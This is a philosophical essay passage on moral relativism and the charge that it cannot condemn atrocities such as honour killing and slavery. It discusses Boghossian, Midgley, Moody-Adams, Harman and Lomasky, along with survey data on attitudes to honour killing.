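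This seems to describe the dispute between the outsider and the brother fairly well. She is trying to stop him and people like him, and she would not be satisfied if he merely corrected an opinion. But supporters of rival football teams also have conflicting attitudes, and none of them is making a mistake. The account therefore gives the objector a real conflict between the two people, but not an error on the brother's part.

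Sodoma's own solution relies on what the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute over how a word should be used. If two people can both see exactly how tall a man is and still argue about whether he is "tall", they are probably arguing about where to set the threshold. Two people who disagree about whether waterboarding is torture may likewise be using different definitions, each saying something true by his own, but it matters a great deal which definition people use. Sodoma suggests that the outsider literally says that the killing violates her standards, and in saying so she advocates applying the word "wrong" according to those standards, while the brother advocates applying it according to his.

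It sounds wrong to say that someone protesting against a killing is arguing about a word. Sodoma replies that speakers needn't have correct views about linguistics, and that an argument about a word can also be about something important. But suppose the brother's society agreed to use "wrong" only for what B forbids, invented another word for what its own members must not do, and went on killing disobedient daughters. The outsider would have won the argument about the word, but it would be no comfort to her. Sodoma could say that the dispute is over which standards should play the role that "wrong" now plays in guiding people's behaviour. That is more plausible, but the two people are then disagreeing about how to treat daughters, not about a word.

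Sodoma's proposal has another consequence, which helps the objector. If moral words have a function, some standards may serve it better than others. Sundell's example is a person who bakes cupcakes and calls them "tasty" by a wildly unsuitable standard. She says something true, but she has still made a mistake. The brother may have made a mistake too, by a measure that doesn't come from the outsider's code. Relativists would have to give up the claim that all codes are on a par and say only that some are. Sodoma thinks Velleman and Wong can accept this, because they already hold that moralities have a function. Whether the brother is mistaken depends on what that function is. If it is to get people to cooperate, a harsh family code might perform it quite well.

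### Whether a relative judgment condemns anyone

In *Relativism about Morality*, Boghossian argues that relativists lose more than the ability to disagree about morality. He thinks that relativising a moral judgment to a code turns it into a judgment that is no longer moral.

Boghossian starts from successful cases of relativisation in physics. People used to think that an object was either moving or not. Galileo taught them that it moves only relative to a frame of reference, and that no frame is privileged, so "moves" gave way to "moves relative to F". A moral relativist makes the same substitution, with a moral code as F. Instead of "It is right to educate girls", she says that it is right to educate girls according to her code. She can add that it is wrong according to the code of the Taliban. Both statements are true, and the Taliban can accept both, because she has only described two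 codes and hasn't recommended educating anybody. Boghossian concludes that the relativist has eliminated moral judgment while claiming to preserve it.

According to Boghossian, talk of motion survived being made relative to a frame of reference because such a frame, unlike a moral code, is not a set of opinions. He compares morality on the relativist's view to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. "Phlogiston according to theory T" refers to part of what a theory says, not to a kind of phlogiston.

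A relativist could avoid this by making right and wrong depend on circumstances rather than on moral codes. But then a single principle holds for everyone, as it does for Harman's drivers, who should keep left in England and right in France. Boghossian sees a dilemma here, because this option keeps morality but brings back absolute moral truths, while relativising to codes avoids those truths but loses morality.

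The argument looks strong when applied to the killing. If the outsider tells the brother that what he did was wrong according to B's code, the brother can reply that he knows this and never claimed otherwise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia offers one reply on the relativist's behalf. When a member of B says "wrong for us" to other members of B, the speaker is telling them what they must not do, not merely reporting their beliefs. A relative judgment can therefore guide action, which is enough to answer Boghossian as long as everyone in the conversation lives in B. But the reply fails in the case the objection is about, where the person to be told, like the brother, belongs to a different society and so is not one of "us".

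A truth relativist has a better reply. When she says "the killing was wrong", she does not mention a code. Her theory specifies when that sentence is true, but doesn't translate it. Likewise, a utilitarian who thinks that acts are wrong when they reduce total happiness is not merely reporting on happiness when she calls something wrong. The brother can agree that the killing violates B's code, but he can't agree that it was wrong unless he changes his mind. So the outsider has not said only what everyone can accept. Boghossian denies that relativising truth instead of wrongness helps, though he gives his reasons elsewhere.

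His argument seems decisive against anyone who proposes replacing "wrong" with "wrong according to code M". It has much less force against someone who keeps saying "wrong" and offers a theory of when such judgments are true. The outsider can describe both codes in a philosophy seminar and condemn the killing afterwards without taking anything back. But the outsider still has no reason to offer the brother for giving up his view. An objectivist may not have a reason that would persuade him either, but she can at least say that he has failed to see something.

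### From whose standpoint they are equally right

The symmetry charge was that, if relativism is true, the person who condemns an atrocity and the person who approves of it are equally right. The truth relativist can reply that nobody who assesses the two judgments will find them equally true. The outsider finds her own judgment true and the brother's false, and he finds the reverse. To find them equally true, someone would have to assess each judgment by the code of the person who made it, and on this theory nobody assesses moral claims that way. Someone with no code would not find them equally true either, because she could not assess them.

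Boghossian calls the thesis that radically different ways of seeing the world are equally valid "Equal Validity", and he takes it to be characteristic of relativism. Sodoma points out that it is unclear from what perspective anyone could make this claim, since it seems to presuppose the absolute standard that relativists deny. Pérez-Navarro cites the philosopher Martin Kusch, who has gathered evidence that nearly all self-described relativists reject Equal Validity. A contextualist has more trouble here, because she has to accept that the brother's statement is true even if she judges his code to be bad by her own.

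Sturgeon thinks this reply is too easy. If you assess someone's opinions by standards she rejects, he says, you should believe that your standards are correct and hers are not, so you can't suppose that yours are no closer to the truth than hers.

In one sense the outsider does believe that her code is better than A's, because by her standards what A's code allows families to do to their daughters counts against it. But the brother can say the same about her code, and nearly any code will pass when judged by its own standards. Brogaard makes a similar point about contextualism, on which "my moral standards are correct" is true no matter what the speaker's standards are. Sturgeon wants the outsider to think that her standards are better in a way that does not depend on her already having them, which she can't do while remaining a relativist.

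The objector is right that something is missing from the relativist's condemnation, though it is harder to say how much this matters. The relativist outsider still holds that the killing was wrong, that the brother's defence of it is false, and that someone should have stopped him. But she can't explain his error as an objectivist can, by saying that he failed to see a fact about his sister's claim to her own life. She has to say that he missed no facts and cared about the wrong things, judged by her own standards.

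### Whether she should suspend judgment

The brother's view is true by his code, and the outsider would probably share it if she had grown up in his family. Should she be less sure that the killing was wrong?

Pérez-Navarro argues that someone who condemns a practice others accept should suspend judgment about it if contextualism is correct, but not if truth relativism is. In his first example, Alice thinks it morally wrong to eat black pudding, which contains blood, and Beth disagrees. A contextualist says that both speak truly, which seems suitably tolerant in this case. He then turns to female genital mutilation, which Alice says is wrong and Beth says is not. The contextualist again has to say that both speak truly, but Alice wants to know whether the practice is wrong, not just whether it is wrong by someone's standards. Since neither standard takes priority over the other, Pérez-Navarro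 thinks that she can only suspend judgment.

This is unfair to contextualists. If Beth correctly says that she isn't hungry, Alice doesn't become unsure whether she herself is hungry. A contextualist thinks that Alice's question about genital mutilation is about what her own code forbids, and she knows the answer. She may be disappointed that there is no further question, but she is not undecided. Contextualism has a different serious defect, which is that it prevents Alice from rejecting what Beth says.

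Pérez-Navarro's argument about truth relativism is more convincing. Alice has only her own standard, and she cannot "jump over it" to judge the practice from a neutral standpoint. She can imagine how things look to Beth, and the comparison might even lead her to revise her standard. But when she asks whether genital mutilation is wrong, she answers by her own standard, and the answer is clear. Pérez-Navarro also says that relativism forbids her to suspend judgment. That can't be right in general, because people are often unsure what their own standards imply, and then they should suspend judgment. But the outsider has no such doubts about the killing.

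She might still worry that she holds her standards only because of where she was born. This thought is uncomfortable for an objectivist, because if upbringing explains her moral beliefs, the moral facts may have played no part in forming them, and she may have missed those facts. A relativist doesn't think her fundamental standards were ever supposed to match such facts, so learning that she got them from her parents should trouble her less. In a passage Pérez-Navarro quotes, Prinz makes the related claim that relativism makes intolerance psychologically hard to sustain, yet "does not force a choice between debilitating self-doubt and arrogant self-assurance".

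Pérez-Navarro thinks that objectivists must either take their own standard to be the objective one, which would make them infallible, or admit that they may never reach the objective standard, in which case they should suspend judgment about everything. If they go on condemning genital mutilation, he says, they are behaving like relativists. But people who believe in objective facts are confident about many things without claiming to be infallible. A historian can be quite sure that the Holocaust happened while admitting that historians sometimes make mistakes. An objectivist can be just as sure that it was wrong, if she has good enough grounds, and Pérez-Navarro doesn't show that such grounds are impossible.

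The outsider can keep her confidence whether or not she is a relativist. But if she is one, what reassures her will also reassure the brother. Suppose he has read the same philosophers. He knows that her view is true by her code and that he would probably share it if he had grown up in B. He also knows that he can't judge from outside his own standard, which permits what he did. He has no more reason than she has to suspend judgment. An argument can change his mind only if it starts from something that he or his society already accepts.

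## Whether the society's own standards permit the practice

The running example assumes that A's code permits what the brother did, but in real cases someone has to show that it does. The permission argument and the silence argument both rely on the premise that some societies' codes permitted slavery, and neither works for a society whose own standards condemned it. Internal criticism judges a practice by the standards of the society that practises it. An appraiser relativist can already condemn the brother by her own code, so she needs internal criticism mainly to persuade people like him. An agent relativist who goes by the society's code has no other way to condemn him.

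### Whose acceptance makes a code the society's

The English philosopher Mary Midgley's essay *Trying Out One's New Sword* discusses the classical Japanese verb *tsujigiri*, which means to try out a new sword on a chance wayfarer. She wrote it for *The Listener* in 1977, according to Kidd's *The Works of Mary Midgley* (2015). A samurai's sword had to cut through a person from the shoulder to the opposite flank at one blow. A warrior who bungled the stroke could injure his honour, offend his ancestors and even let down his emperor, so he tested the sword on any passer-by who was not another samurai.

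Midgley argues against "moral isolationism", the view that we can't understand any culture except our own well enough to judge it. Relativists needn't be isolationists, but one of her arguments also applies to claims about what a society endorses. She asks whether isolationism rules out praise as well as blame. Somebody who knows too little about medieval Japan to call the samurai brutal also knows too little to call him honourable, or to say that what he did was right for the Japanese. The claim that a society's code permits a practice needs evidence, like any other claim about that society.

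Midgley says that people who object to criticism of the samurai soon start defending him. They explain the ideals of discipline and devotion behind the custom, and may add that the wayfarers didn't seriously mind and accepted the arrangement in principle. She replies that justifying an act by the victim's consent is a modern Western idea, which would probably never have occurred to a samurai. If his defender wants to use it, we can ask for good evidence that the wayfarers were willing. Midgley doesn't claim to know that they refused, and she doesn't need to, because the defender is the one claiming that they consented.

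The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams develops the point in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). She says that if we assume medieval Japan uniformly approved of the practice, we have to assume that endangered passers-by would generally have consented to it. Miranda Fricker, who quotes this in *Styles of Moral Relativism*, doubts that consent is quite the issue, because people can refuse to consent to something that their better judgment endorses. A thief doesn't consent to prison, but he may think that thieves belong there. Fricker still accepts the general point, because the wayfarer would not have endorsed the practice in any sense, and neither would people who cared about him or who could see that they might be next. A custom may be only what some people can get away with and others have resigned themselves to. She notes that few of us are tempted to believe in a "mafia moral culture"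 shared by the mafia and its victims.

According to Feleppa (2000), in *Book Review*, Moody-Adams thinks relativists wrongly assume that a culture is an integrated whole and that it is self-contained. She draws on criticisms of anthropologists, who often generalised from a narrow range of informants and took the views of some groups as authoritative while neglecting those of subordinate or oppressed groups. Anthropologists who studied the same society often produced conflicting accounts of it. She also objects to Margaret Mead's advice that fieldworkers assume each culture has consistent premises, many of them unknown to its average member. A fieldworker who followed this advice could attribute to people a code that none of them would recognise.

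Moody-Adams argues that people can question their own customs even in small traditional societies. This requires only that a practice disadvantages some group, and that those who benefit from it would not have chosen to be in that group. The samurai meet the second condition rather clearly, since they exempted one another from the practice.

This shows that relativists have been careless about evidence, but it doesn't settle whose acceptance counts. The usual answer, as Kagan describes it in *Relativism*, is that a society has a particular moral code if enough of its members accept that code. He compares this to grammar. The rules of Mexican Spanish hold because Mexican speakers largely agree about them, even though not everyone accepts every rule. But everyone who speaks a language helps settle its grammar, and nobody dies because others reject their usage. Fricker quotes the philosopher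 Neil Levy, who says that if we call *tsujigiri* permissible in medieval Japan, we let the samurai "dictate what counts as morality for everyone".

If the relativist takes a society's standards to be whatever most of its members accept, those standards probably don't permit the samurai's practice. But a majority can persecute a minority, and fewer than one German in a hundred was Jewish when Hitler came to power. If she requires the victims to agree, she rules out nearly every atrocity, but she also lets burglars veto the rule that sends them to prison. She might give a veto only to people who have done nothing to deserve the harm. That won't help the daughter, because people in A, including her brother, think she deserved it, and the outsider disagrees.

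It is also unclear what a relativist should say about a divided society. Kagan suggests that the relativist might say morality there doesn't settle the disputed question, or that whatever the code doesn't forbid is permissible. The second option has the ugly consequence that if half the people in A abhorred these killings and half approved, the killings would be permissible, because the code wouldn't forbid them.

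A relativist could instead look for an agreement among the society's members, as Harman does for some moral judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a few members may have held great power over the rest when the agreement was made. The weaker members might have been prudent to accept the terms, but it isn't obvious that their acceptance gave the terms any moral authority. If a daughter in A goes along with the custom because she has nowhere else to live, her agreement does little to make the custom right.

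### What surveys of honour killing show

For *The World's Muslims* (2013), Pew Research Center asked Muslims in 23 countries whether honour killings like the brother's are ever justified as punishment for sex before or outside marriage. According to Pew's summary, reproduced on the blog Echidne of the Snakes (2013), at least half of respondents in 14 of the countries said such killings are never justified when the accused is a woman, and at least half in 15 countries said so when the accused is a man. Only in Afghanistan and Iraq did majorities (60% in each) call the killing of women often or sometimes justified, and only in Afghanistan did a majority (59%) say the same about killing men. These results cover only the Muslims in each country.

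The survey also shows that it is hard to infer from people's shared values whether they approve of a killing. Strong majorities in nearly every country condemned sex outside marriage, including 96% in Jordan and 95% in Egypt. Yet in most of the countries where Pew Research Center asked about honour killing, majorities said it is never justified. Many people evidently think it is wrong for a woman to have sex outside marriage but never justified to kill her for it.

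For *Honor Killing Attitudes Amongst Adolescents in Amman, Jordan*, the criminologists Manuel Eisner and Lana Ghuneim surveyed 856 ninth-graders, with an average age of 14.6, at 14 schools. The questionnaire described situations in which someone might think a killing justified and asked the students how far they agreed. According to the University of Cambridge, where the two researchers worked, 46.1% of the boys and 22.1% of the girls agreed with at least two of the honour-killing situations, and support in the whole sample was 33.4%. The paper's abstract gives slightly lower figures, about 40% of boys and 20% of girls. By either count, supporters were a minority of both sexes, though a large minority of the boys.

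Within the city, support was 61% among students from the least educated families and 21.1% among those with a university graduate in the family. Eisner and Ghuneim found no connection between support and how religious the students were.

These numbers are difficult to reduce to a single code. A clear majority of teenagers from the least educated families approve of honour killing, but most teenagers in the whole sample don't. The law has also changed. Until 2001 an article of the penal code exempted a man from any penalty if he caught his wife or a close female relative committing adultery and killed her. The government later criminalised honour killing more strictly, and in 2009 it set up a special court for these crimes. So the answer depends on the group and the year, and the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that choosing the relevant group is itself a morally significant question. A relativist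 who chooses the poorest families of Amman, for example, has decided that the girls in those families must live by what their neighbours accept.

More basically, the figures show at most what people approve of, which may differ from what their deeper standards imply. A boy of fourteen who ticks "agree" may be repeating what he has heard at home, and might change his mind if pressed. Not all the critics come from abroad. Jabali (2025), of An-Najah National University in Nablus, studied Palestinian students' attitudes to honour killing and recommends changing those attitudes by reshaping social norms.

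### What people approve of and what their standards imply

Even if nearly everyone in A approves of the killing, A's code may forbid it, because a code includes what its fundamental standards imply. People can misunderstand a code they share, just as native speakers can misdescribe the grammar of their own language. The relativist can therefore say that a whole society has made a moral mistake. Kagan allows for such mistakes in *Relativism*, though he thinks that on the most natural version of the theory a code's basic principles cannot themselves be mistaken.

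Suppose people in A believe that parents must protect their children and that only a court may put anyone to death. They have always made an exception for disobedient daughters without thinking about why. The woman in A could argue that nothing else they believe supports the exception. If she is right, the agent relativist can say that the brother acted wrongly by his own society's standards.

But the brother can cite a standard too. He says that a family must defend its honour, and that a daughter who disgraces it forfeits her claim to protection. Steward had this kind of difficulty in mind when he doubted that anyone could pick out a culture's good values and use them against its bad ones. The relativist needs a way to tell which standard is more fundamental. She can't appeal to one being morally better, because then she would be judging A's code by something outside it.

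She could ask which standard people in A would keep if they saw that the two conflict. That is an empirical question, though different people might give different answers. She could also ask which standard explains more of what they do. This test might favour the woman, who can point to all that parents in A do for their children, even disobedient ones, before marriage becomes an issue. Neither test guarantees a humane answer, since both could favour the brother in a society that organises most of its life around family honour.

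Relativists who rely heavily on internal criticism also risk undermining their own view. Moody-Adams believes that people can disagree about morality only if they agree about many of the basic concepts, and Feleppa calls this perhaps her most compelling argument against relativism. The usual case for relativism starts from deep differences between societies. If every society that kept slaves or killed its daughters had standards that condemned the practice, then those societies differed from ours less than relativists supposed, and relativism has less to explain.

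### Approval that depends on false beliefs

Prinz replied to the complaint about Hitler partly by pointing out that Hitler had many of his facts wrong. Such errors matter for internal criticism. A German in 1942 might believe that a people may kill to defend itself, and approve of the deportations because he also believes the propaganda about a Jewish conspiracy to destroy Germany. There was no conspiracy, so his standard does not permit the deportations. Likewise, if a slaveholder thinks slavery is justified only because racial pseudo-science has convinced him that black people can't govern their own lives, his standards don't justify slavery.

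A relativist can discount approval that rests on false beliefs without adding anything to her theory, as long as a code includes what its standards imply given the facts. (Some relativists go further and deny that a code resting on falsehoods is valid at all.) In these cases, the critic can tell people that they are wrong by their own standards and prove it with evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's code.

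This concedes too much. If the German's only mistake was believing in a conspiracy, then he could have been right to deport Jewish children if some Jewish adults had been plotting against Germany. If the slaveholder's only mistake was his biology, then slavery would have been acceptable for people who really couldn't manage their own affairs. Most people who condemn these practices reject both conclusions. They think that the standards were wrong as well as the factual beliefs, or that no decent standard would treat such facts as a justification.

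It is also hard to know whether the false beliefs produced the approval or the approval produced the beliefs. People who profit from slavery have a motive to believe whatever makes it look acceptable, and if someone refutes one theory, they may adopt another. Moody-Adams, as Feleppa reports, attributes the acceptance of slavery to what Aquinas called "affected ignorance", by which she means that people chose not to find out about unjust practices or refused to admit that what they knew was morally relevant. If so, the slaveholders' ignorance is some evidence that they had standards by which slavery was wrong, because people who saw nothing shameful in slavery would have had less reason to avoid the facts about it.

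The survey in Amman gives only limited support to the idea that approval of honour killing rests on a factual mistake. Students were more likely to approve if they had patriarchal and collectivist views, thought female chastity important, and tended to excuse aggression in general. These are mostly matters of value. Approval was much lower in educated families, which might mean that information changes people's minds, but such families may also just have different values, and the survey doesn't show which explanation is correct.

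### Whether the first abolitionist was wrong

Suppose that A's code does permit the killing, even when people there have the facts right and have worked out what the code implies. The woman in A says that the killing is wrong anyway. If A's code determines what is right and wrong in A, she is mistaken by definition, and so was the first abolitionist in any society whose code permitted slavery.

One of two replies Kagan offers the relativist is that the reformer was correcting a common misunderstanding of the code, not attacking it. This fits part of the history of American slavery. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that people in the United States were arguing against slavery before the Civil War, and that progress eventually came as others accepted the implications of values they already held. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, held his audience to the Declaration of Independence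 they were celebrating when he spoke about the Fourth of July in 1852. Moody-Adams, following the political theorist Michael Walzer, believes that effective critics generally work this way, "by reinterpretation of moral concepts and values already shared". She denies that moral theories ever lead to genuinely new discoveries.

A society that proclaims equality and keeps slaves can also make its values consistent by giving up equality. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, said in a speech in Savannah that the founders had been wrong to assume the races were equal, and that the new government rested on the opposite idea. Like Douglass, he was trying to remove a conflict between his society's principles and its practice. The relativist can rightly reply that Stephens relied on a falsehood about race, but this reply would not work against a Confederate who admitted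 that black people were his equals in every ability and said he preferred to drop the principle and keep the slaves.

Kagan's other reply concerns a reformer who does attack the code. Her claim is false when she makes it, but she may be able to change her compatriots' attitudes by appealing to other values or sentiments they share. If she persuades enough of them, the code changes and her claim becomes true. New usages start out as mistakes and become grammatical in much the same way.

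This is coherent, but it makes the truth of what the reformer says depend on whether she succeeds. As she changes people's minds, slavery goes from permissible to wrong, even if the slaves' lives stay the same. If the slaveholders had suppressed her movement, she would have remained mistaken. A reformer who understood the theory could not honestly say that slavery was wrong, only something like "let us make it wrong". Some reforms, such as changes to inheritance rules, are like that, but abolitionists said that slaveholders were already wronging the people they owned.

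An appraiser relativist who uses each speaker's own code has no such problem, since what the abolitionist says is true from the start. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many relativists like their view because it makes morality more than a matter of individual opinion, and they lose that advantage if each person's own standards are decisive. They would also have to explain what authority those standards have beyond the fact that the person accepts them. People sometimes conclude that their own values were mistaken, which suggests that they don't think accepting a value is enough to make it right.

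### Whether abolition was progress or only change

An appraiser relativist can judge by her current standards that abolition was progress. Critics reply that progress requires a standard that applied both before and after the change.

Where abolitionists drew out values that people already held, those values provide a standard for judging abolition. A planter who called abolition a decline would have been wrong by his own code, so he couldn't answer that his critics were using a different one. This gives the relativist a stronger criticism than applying only her present code to the past, and it is all she needs against a planter who sincerely believed in the Declaration of Independence.

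According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some supposed cases of moral progress may not be like this. Where the fundamental values changed, the relativist can judge the change only by her current standards. If later changes in a country's values led it to bring back slavery, its citizens could call that progress by their standards too.

A relativist might try to distinguish the two changes by how they came about. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argues that someone can occasionally see, by an effort of imagination, that a rival moral tradition is rationally superior to their own. The relativist could borrow part of this idea and count a change as progress only if people made it after learning more about those the practice affects and hearing from them. Abolition does fairly well by this test, since former slaves wrote and lectured widely about what had happened to them. To return to slavery,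 people would probably have to stop listening to such accounts, so that change would not count as progress.

This test has the advantage of not assuming that abolition was right, but it does assume that slaves deserve a hearing, which a planter might deny. In that case, the relativist has moved the disagreement from whether slavery is wrong to whether a slave's account of it matters. More people will agree with her about the second question, but a planter who disagrees is making no mistake by his own standards.

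### A society that knows what it is doing

In another version of A, an internal critic would have nothing to appeal to. Nearly everyone approves of the killings, women as much as men. They have no false beliefs about marriage or daughters, they have listened to people who lost a sister, and their standards are consistent. Even the daughter accepted the custom. She married for love against her own judgment, as people sometimes break promises they believe they should keep. If asked a year earlier, she would have said that a family may kill a daughter who does this. She did not consent to die, but her better judgment endorsed the practice. This possibility led Fricker to doubt whether consent is the issue.

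Perhaps no society has ever been like this. Moody-Adams points out that the custom puts women at a grave disadvantage that few men would choose for themselves. Some potential victims do approve of honour killing, but in Amman only about one girl in five did.

The agent relativist can't rely on this. Her theory specifies what would make the killing permissible, so it has to be plausible for hypothetical societies as well as real ones. If she says that no society could be like this, because informed people who listened to the victims would always reject the practice, she is close to giving up relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a similar problem for relativists who give authority to the standards that reasonable and well-informed members of a society would accept: why should only members count, and not all reasonable and well-informed people?

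So she has to say that in this version of A the brother did nothing wrong. That also casts doubt on her verdicts about the easier cases. If people in A had misread their own standards, or had believed something false about daughters, she could say that the killing was wrong, but only because of that mistake. Once they have corrected the mistake and still accept the custom, she has to withdraw the charge, although the brother has killed the same woman for marrying the same man.

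If the outsider in B is an appraiser relativist, she can keep condemning him. But she can no longer tell people in A that they have misunderstood themselves, and she has no new facts to give them. She can still describe the daughter to them and hope they come to care more about her than about the family's name. If they do, they will have adopted a new standard.

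## Limiting relativity to some judgments: Harman, Williams and Fricker

The outsider may find that nothing she says about the daughter gives the brother a reason to think again. Harman thought this limits both how far she can persuade him and which moral words she can properly use about him. In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975; translated into Spanish by José Tovar as *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, 2015), he argued that if the brother really had no reason to spare his sister, the outsider can't properly say that he ought to have spared her. She can still call him brutal and A's custom unjust, because Harman's relativism doesn't cover those judgments.

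Bernard Williams applies relativism only to societies so remote that nobody could now live as their members did, and Miranda Fricker applies it to blame but not to wrongness.

### From "he ought not to" to an agreement

Harman calls a judgment an inner judgment if it says that someone ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was right or wrong of him to do it. "He is evil", "he is a traitor" and "that institution is unjust" are not inner judgments. His argument runs as follows:

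1. Anyone who says that a person morally ought to do something implies that the person has reasons to do it, and endorses those reasons.
2. A person's reasons come from his goals, desires and intentions.
3. So the speaker assumes that the person has certain motivating attitudes, which the speaker and her audience share.
4. These attitudes are intentions to keep to an agreement.
5. So an inner judgment makes sense only about someone who is party to an agreement with the speaker.

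For Harman, people have an agreement if each of them intends to follow some plan or set of principles on the understanding that the others intend to follow it too. They need not have made the agreement formally or at any particular time. Anyone who lacks the intention is outside the agreement, whatever he has promised aloud.

Harman openly assumes step 2 and puts off arguing against Kant, who thought that reason alone can move people to act. Step 4 is a hypothesis that he supports by what it explains. Most people think the duty not to harm others is stronger than the duty to help them, so a doctor may not cut up one patient and use the organs to save five. This difference would be puzzling if morality came from sympathy, but we would expect it from a tacit bargain between rich and poor, strong and weak. They all gain if nobody harms anybody, whereas a strong duty of mutual aid would burden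 the rich and strong heavily and benefit them little.

Lomasky (1979), in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, doubts that the bargain would have this result. The rich would have no reason to accept even a weak duty of charity, since they would nearly always be the givers. He also cites the philosopher Christopher New, who pointed out that a strong, poor man has little to gain by agreeing not to harm a weak, rich one. Lomasky thinks individual rights better explain the difference between harming someone and failing to help. Harming someone interferes with his leading his own life, while a strong duty of aid would leave everyone constantly obliged to help with other people's projects. His criticism matters for atrocities because the people who commit them are usually much stronger than their victims, and a right not to be killed protects someone who has nothing to bargain with.

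Harman could lose this dispute and still have a theory, because steps 1 to 3 restrict inner judgments without mentioning an agreement. He writes the restriction as Ought(A, D, C, M), where A is the agent, D a type of act, C the considerations that bear on it and M a set of motivating attitudes. This means roughly that, given A's attitudes M and the considerations C, A has the best reasons to do D.

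Any account of "ought" needs something like C, the considerations a judgment is relative to. Considering that you promised, you ought to go to the board meeting, but considering that you are the only surviving relative, you ought to go to the funeral. M, the attitudes a judgment is relative to, is harder to notice because speakers normally have in mind attitudes they share with the agent and the audience. It becomes noticeable when a speaker invokes a morality she does not share. For example, a spy whose friend has found her out might tell him that, as a citizen, he ought to turn her in, but that she hopes he won't. Philosophers call this an inverted-commas use of "ought", and Harman does not count it as an inner judgment.

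When the outsider says that the brother ought not to have killed his sister, M includes the concern for a daughter's freedom that people in B share. The brother has no such concern, so the judgment assumes something false about him. The outsider could replace M with attitudes he does have, such as his devotion to the family's honour. But relative to those attitudes, he did nothing he ought not to have done.

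### What Harman allows us to say about Hitler

Harman supports his first step with cases where he thinks an inner judgment sounds wrong, even though we can say many other harsh things.

| Whom we are judging | Why our moral considerations do not move them | What Harman allows | What he rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent beings from space who attack us | Harm to humans doesn't matter to them | They are terrible enemies, to be repelled or even destroyed | They ought not to attack us |
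| Cannibals who eat the only survivor of a shipwreck | They may have no motive to spare a prisoner | Their morality is primitive, and they may be savages | They ought not to have eaten him |
| A contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, on his way to kill a bank manager called Ortcutt | He grew up honouring the "family" and despising everyone else | He is a criminal and an enemy of peaceful citizens, and the police should hunt him down | It would be wrong of him to kill Ortcutt |
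| Hitler | His orders showed that such considerations could not have moved him | He was evil, what he did was wrong, and it ought never to have happened | It was wrong of him to do it |

Some of the permitted judgments contain the words "ought" and "wrong", so Harman has to distinguish several uses of them. A detective waiting at the bank can say that the killer ought to arrive soon, meaning that she expects him. She can say that he ought to use the back door, meaning that this would be the rational way to do the job. She can also say that members of Murder, Incorporated ought not to kill people, meaning that it is terrible that they do. None of these judgments implies that the killer has a moral reason not to kill.

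Harman draws a similar distinction between two uses of "wrong". He lets us say that the killer's act was wrong, which evaluates the act, but not that it was wrong of him, which relates the act to his reasons. He thinks some pacifists already talk like this. They say it would be wrong of them to take part in killing. They refuse to say it is wrong of other people to take part, but they will say it is wrong that other people do.

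The permission argument is much weaker against this version of relativism, because it depends on the premise that a relativist must call slavery right wherever the local code permits it. Harman doesn't have to say so, and in 1975 he neither asserted nor denied that some moralities are objectively better than others. Someone could accept his view of inner judgments and still be a thorough objectivist about which institutions are unjust and which people are evil.

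### Lomasky on whether the words misfire

According to Harman, it would be "a misuse of language" to say that the killer ought not to kill Ortcutt. Lomasky agrees that some inner judgments are misuses of language. If your friend runs over a pedestrian, you can tell him that he ought not to have done it, though you will be mistaken if his brakes failed without warning. But it makes no sense to say this to the car. Lomasky thinks it also makes no sense to say it to a brain-damaged man who has frightened a child by stroking the child's hair, and who stares blankly when the father objects.

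The killer can respond to moral talk, unlike the car or the brain-damaged man. Suppose someone tells him that killing Ortcutt is his job and that he ought to get it over with. He would understand and agree, and it might even encourage him if he has become less keen on the work. So "you ought to kill Ortcutt" makes sense. Lomasky infers that "you ought not to kill Ortcutt" makes sense too, because we would expect the denial of a meaningful statement to be meaningful.

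This argument is a little too quick, because the denial of "you ought to kill him" is "it is not true that you ought to kill him", which leaves the killer free to kill or not. Harman could also reply that the encouragement appeals to loyalty, which the killer has, while the criticism appeals to respect for strangers, which he lacks. Lomasky anticipates this kind of reply and says that Harman uses our sense of what sounds odd as evidence for his theory, so he can't use the theory to explain away a case that doesn't sound odd.

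Lomasky seems to be right about what the words mean. If another gangster told the killer that he ought not to kill Ortcutt, because Ortcutt is the boss's cousin, the killer would understand the sentence. He would understand it just as well from a priest, and would think the priest was wrong.

Lomasky also considers what we say about the killer to other people. He imagines a Kantian who hates murder but thinks people must keep their promises, and who knows that the killer has accepted a contract. The Kantian therefore really wonders whether the killer ought to carry it out, and someone he trusts can answer him by saying "he ought not to kill Ortcutt". Since that sentence is about the killer, Lomasky concludes that such judgments must make sense when made about him, and that they also make sense when addressed to him.

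Lomasky argues that telling the killer he ought not to kill Ortcutt sounds odd because it is pointless. People make moral judgments largely to influence one another, and they don't usually bother if they expect only a sneer. Lomasky also disagrees with Harman about why "it was wrong of Hitler" sounds too weak. Harman says the reason is that Hitler was beyond the reach of our moral considerations, not that he did so much harm. Lomasky thinks the enormity of the crime is enough to explain it. If you watched your friend run someone over and then calmly observed that it is wrong to run people over, the remark would be true but far too weak.

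Harman had tried to rule out this explanation by comparing Hitler with Stalin. An admirer might believe that Stalin foresaw the deaths of millions and went ahead in anguish because the alternative looked even worse. Harman says that if we accept this story, "Stalin ought not to have done it" sounds much less odd than the same judgment of Hitler, although Stalin was also a mass killer. But the story also gives Stalin a justification, and "he ought not to have done it" is a natural way to reject a justification.

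A better test would keep the indifference and make the offence small. Suppose a man with no respect at all for other people's property steals an umbrella. "It was wrong of him to take it" sounds ordinary. If Harman were right, it should sound as odd as the same kind of remark about Hitler, so this case favours Lomasky.

Harman can give up the argument from oddness and keep his conclusion. *What Is Harman Style Relativism* argues that one of his later formulations, about how to assign truth conditions to moral judgments, presupposes a theory of meaning he never supplied. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, a response to critics, Harman says that relativism is primarily a claim about the world, not about language. An act is right or wrong only in relation to a moral framework, and a framework applies to a person only if he has strong reasons to follow it. On this version, "he ought not to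 kill Ortcutt" can make perfect sense, but our framework doesn't apply to the killer unless he has strong reasons to follow it.

### Whether a duty can bind someone who doesn't care

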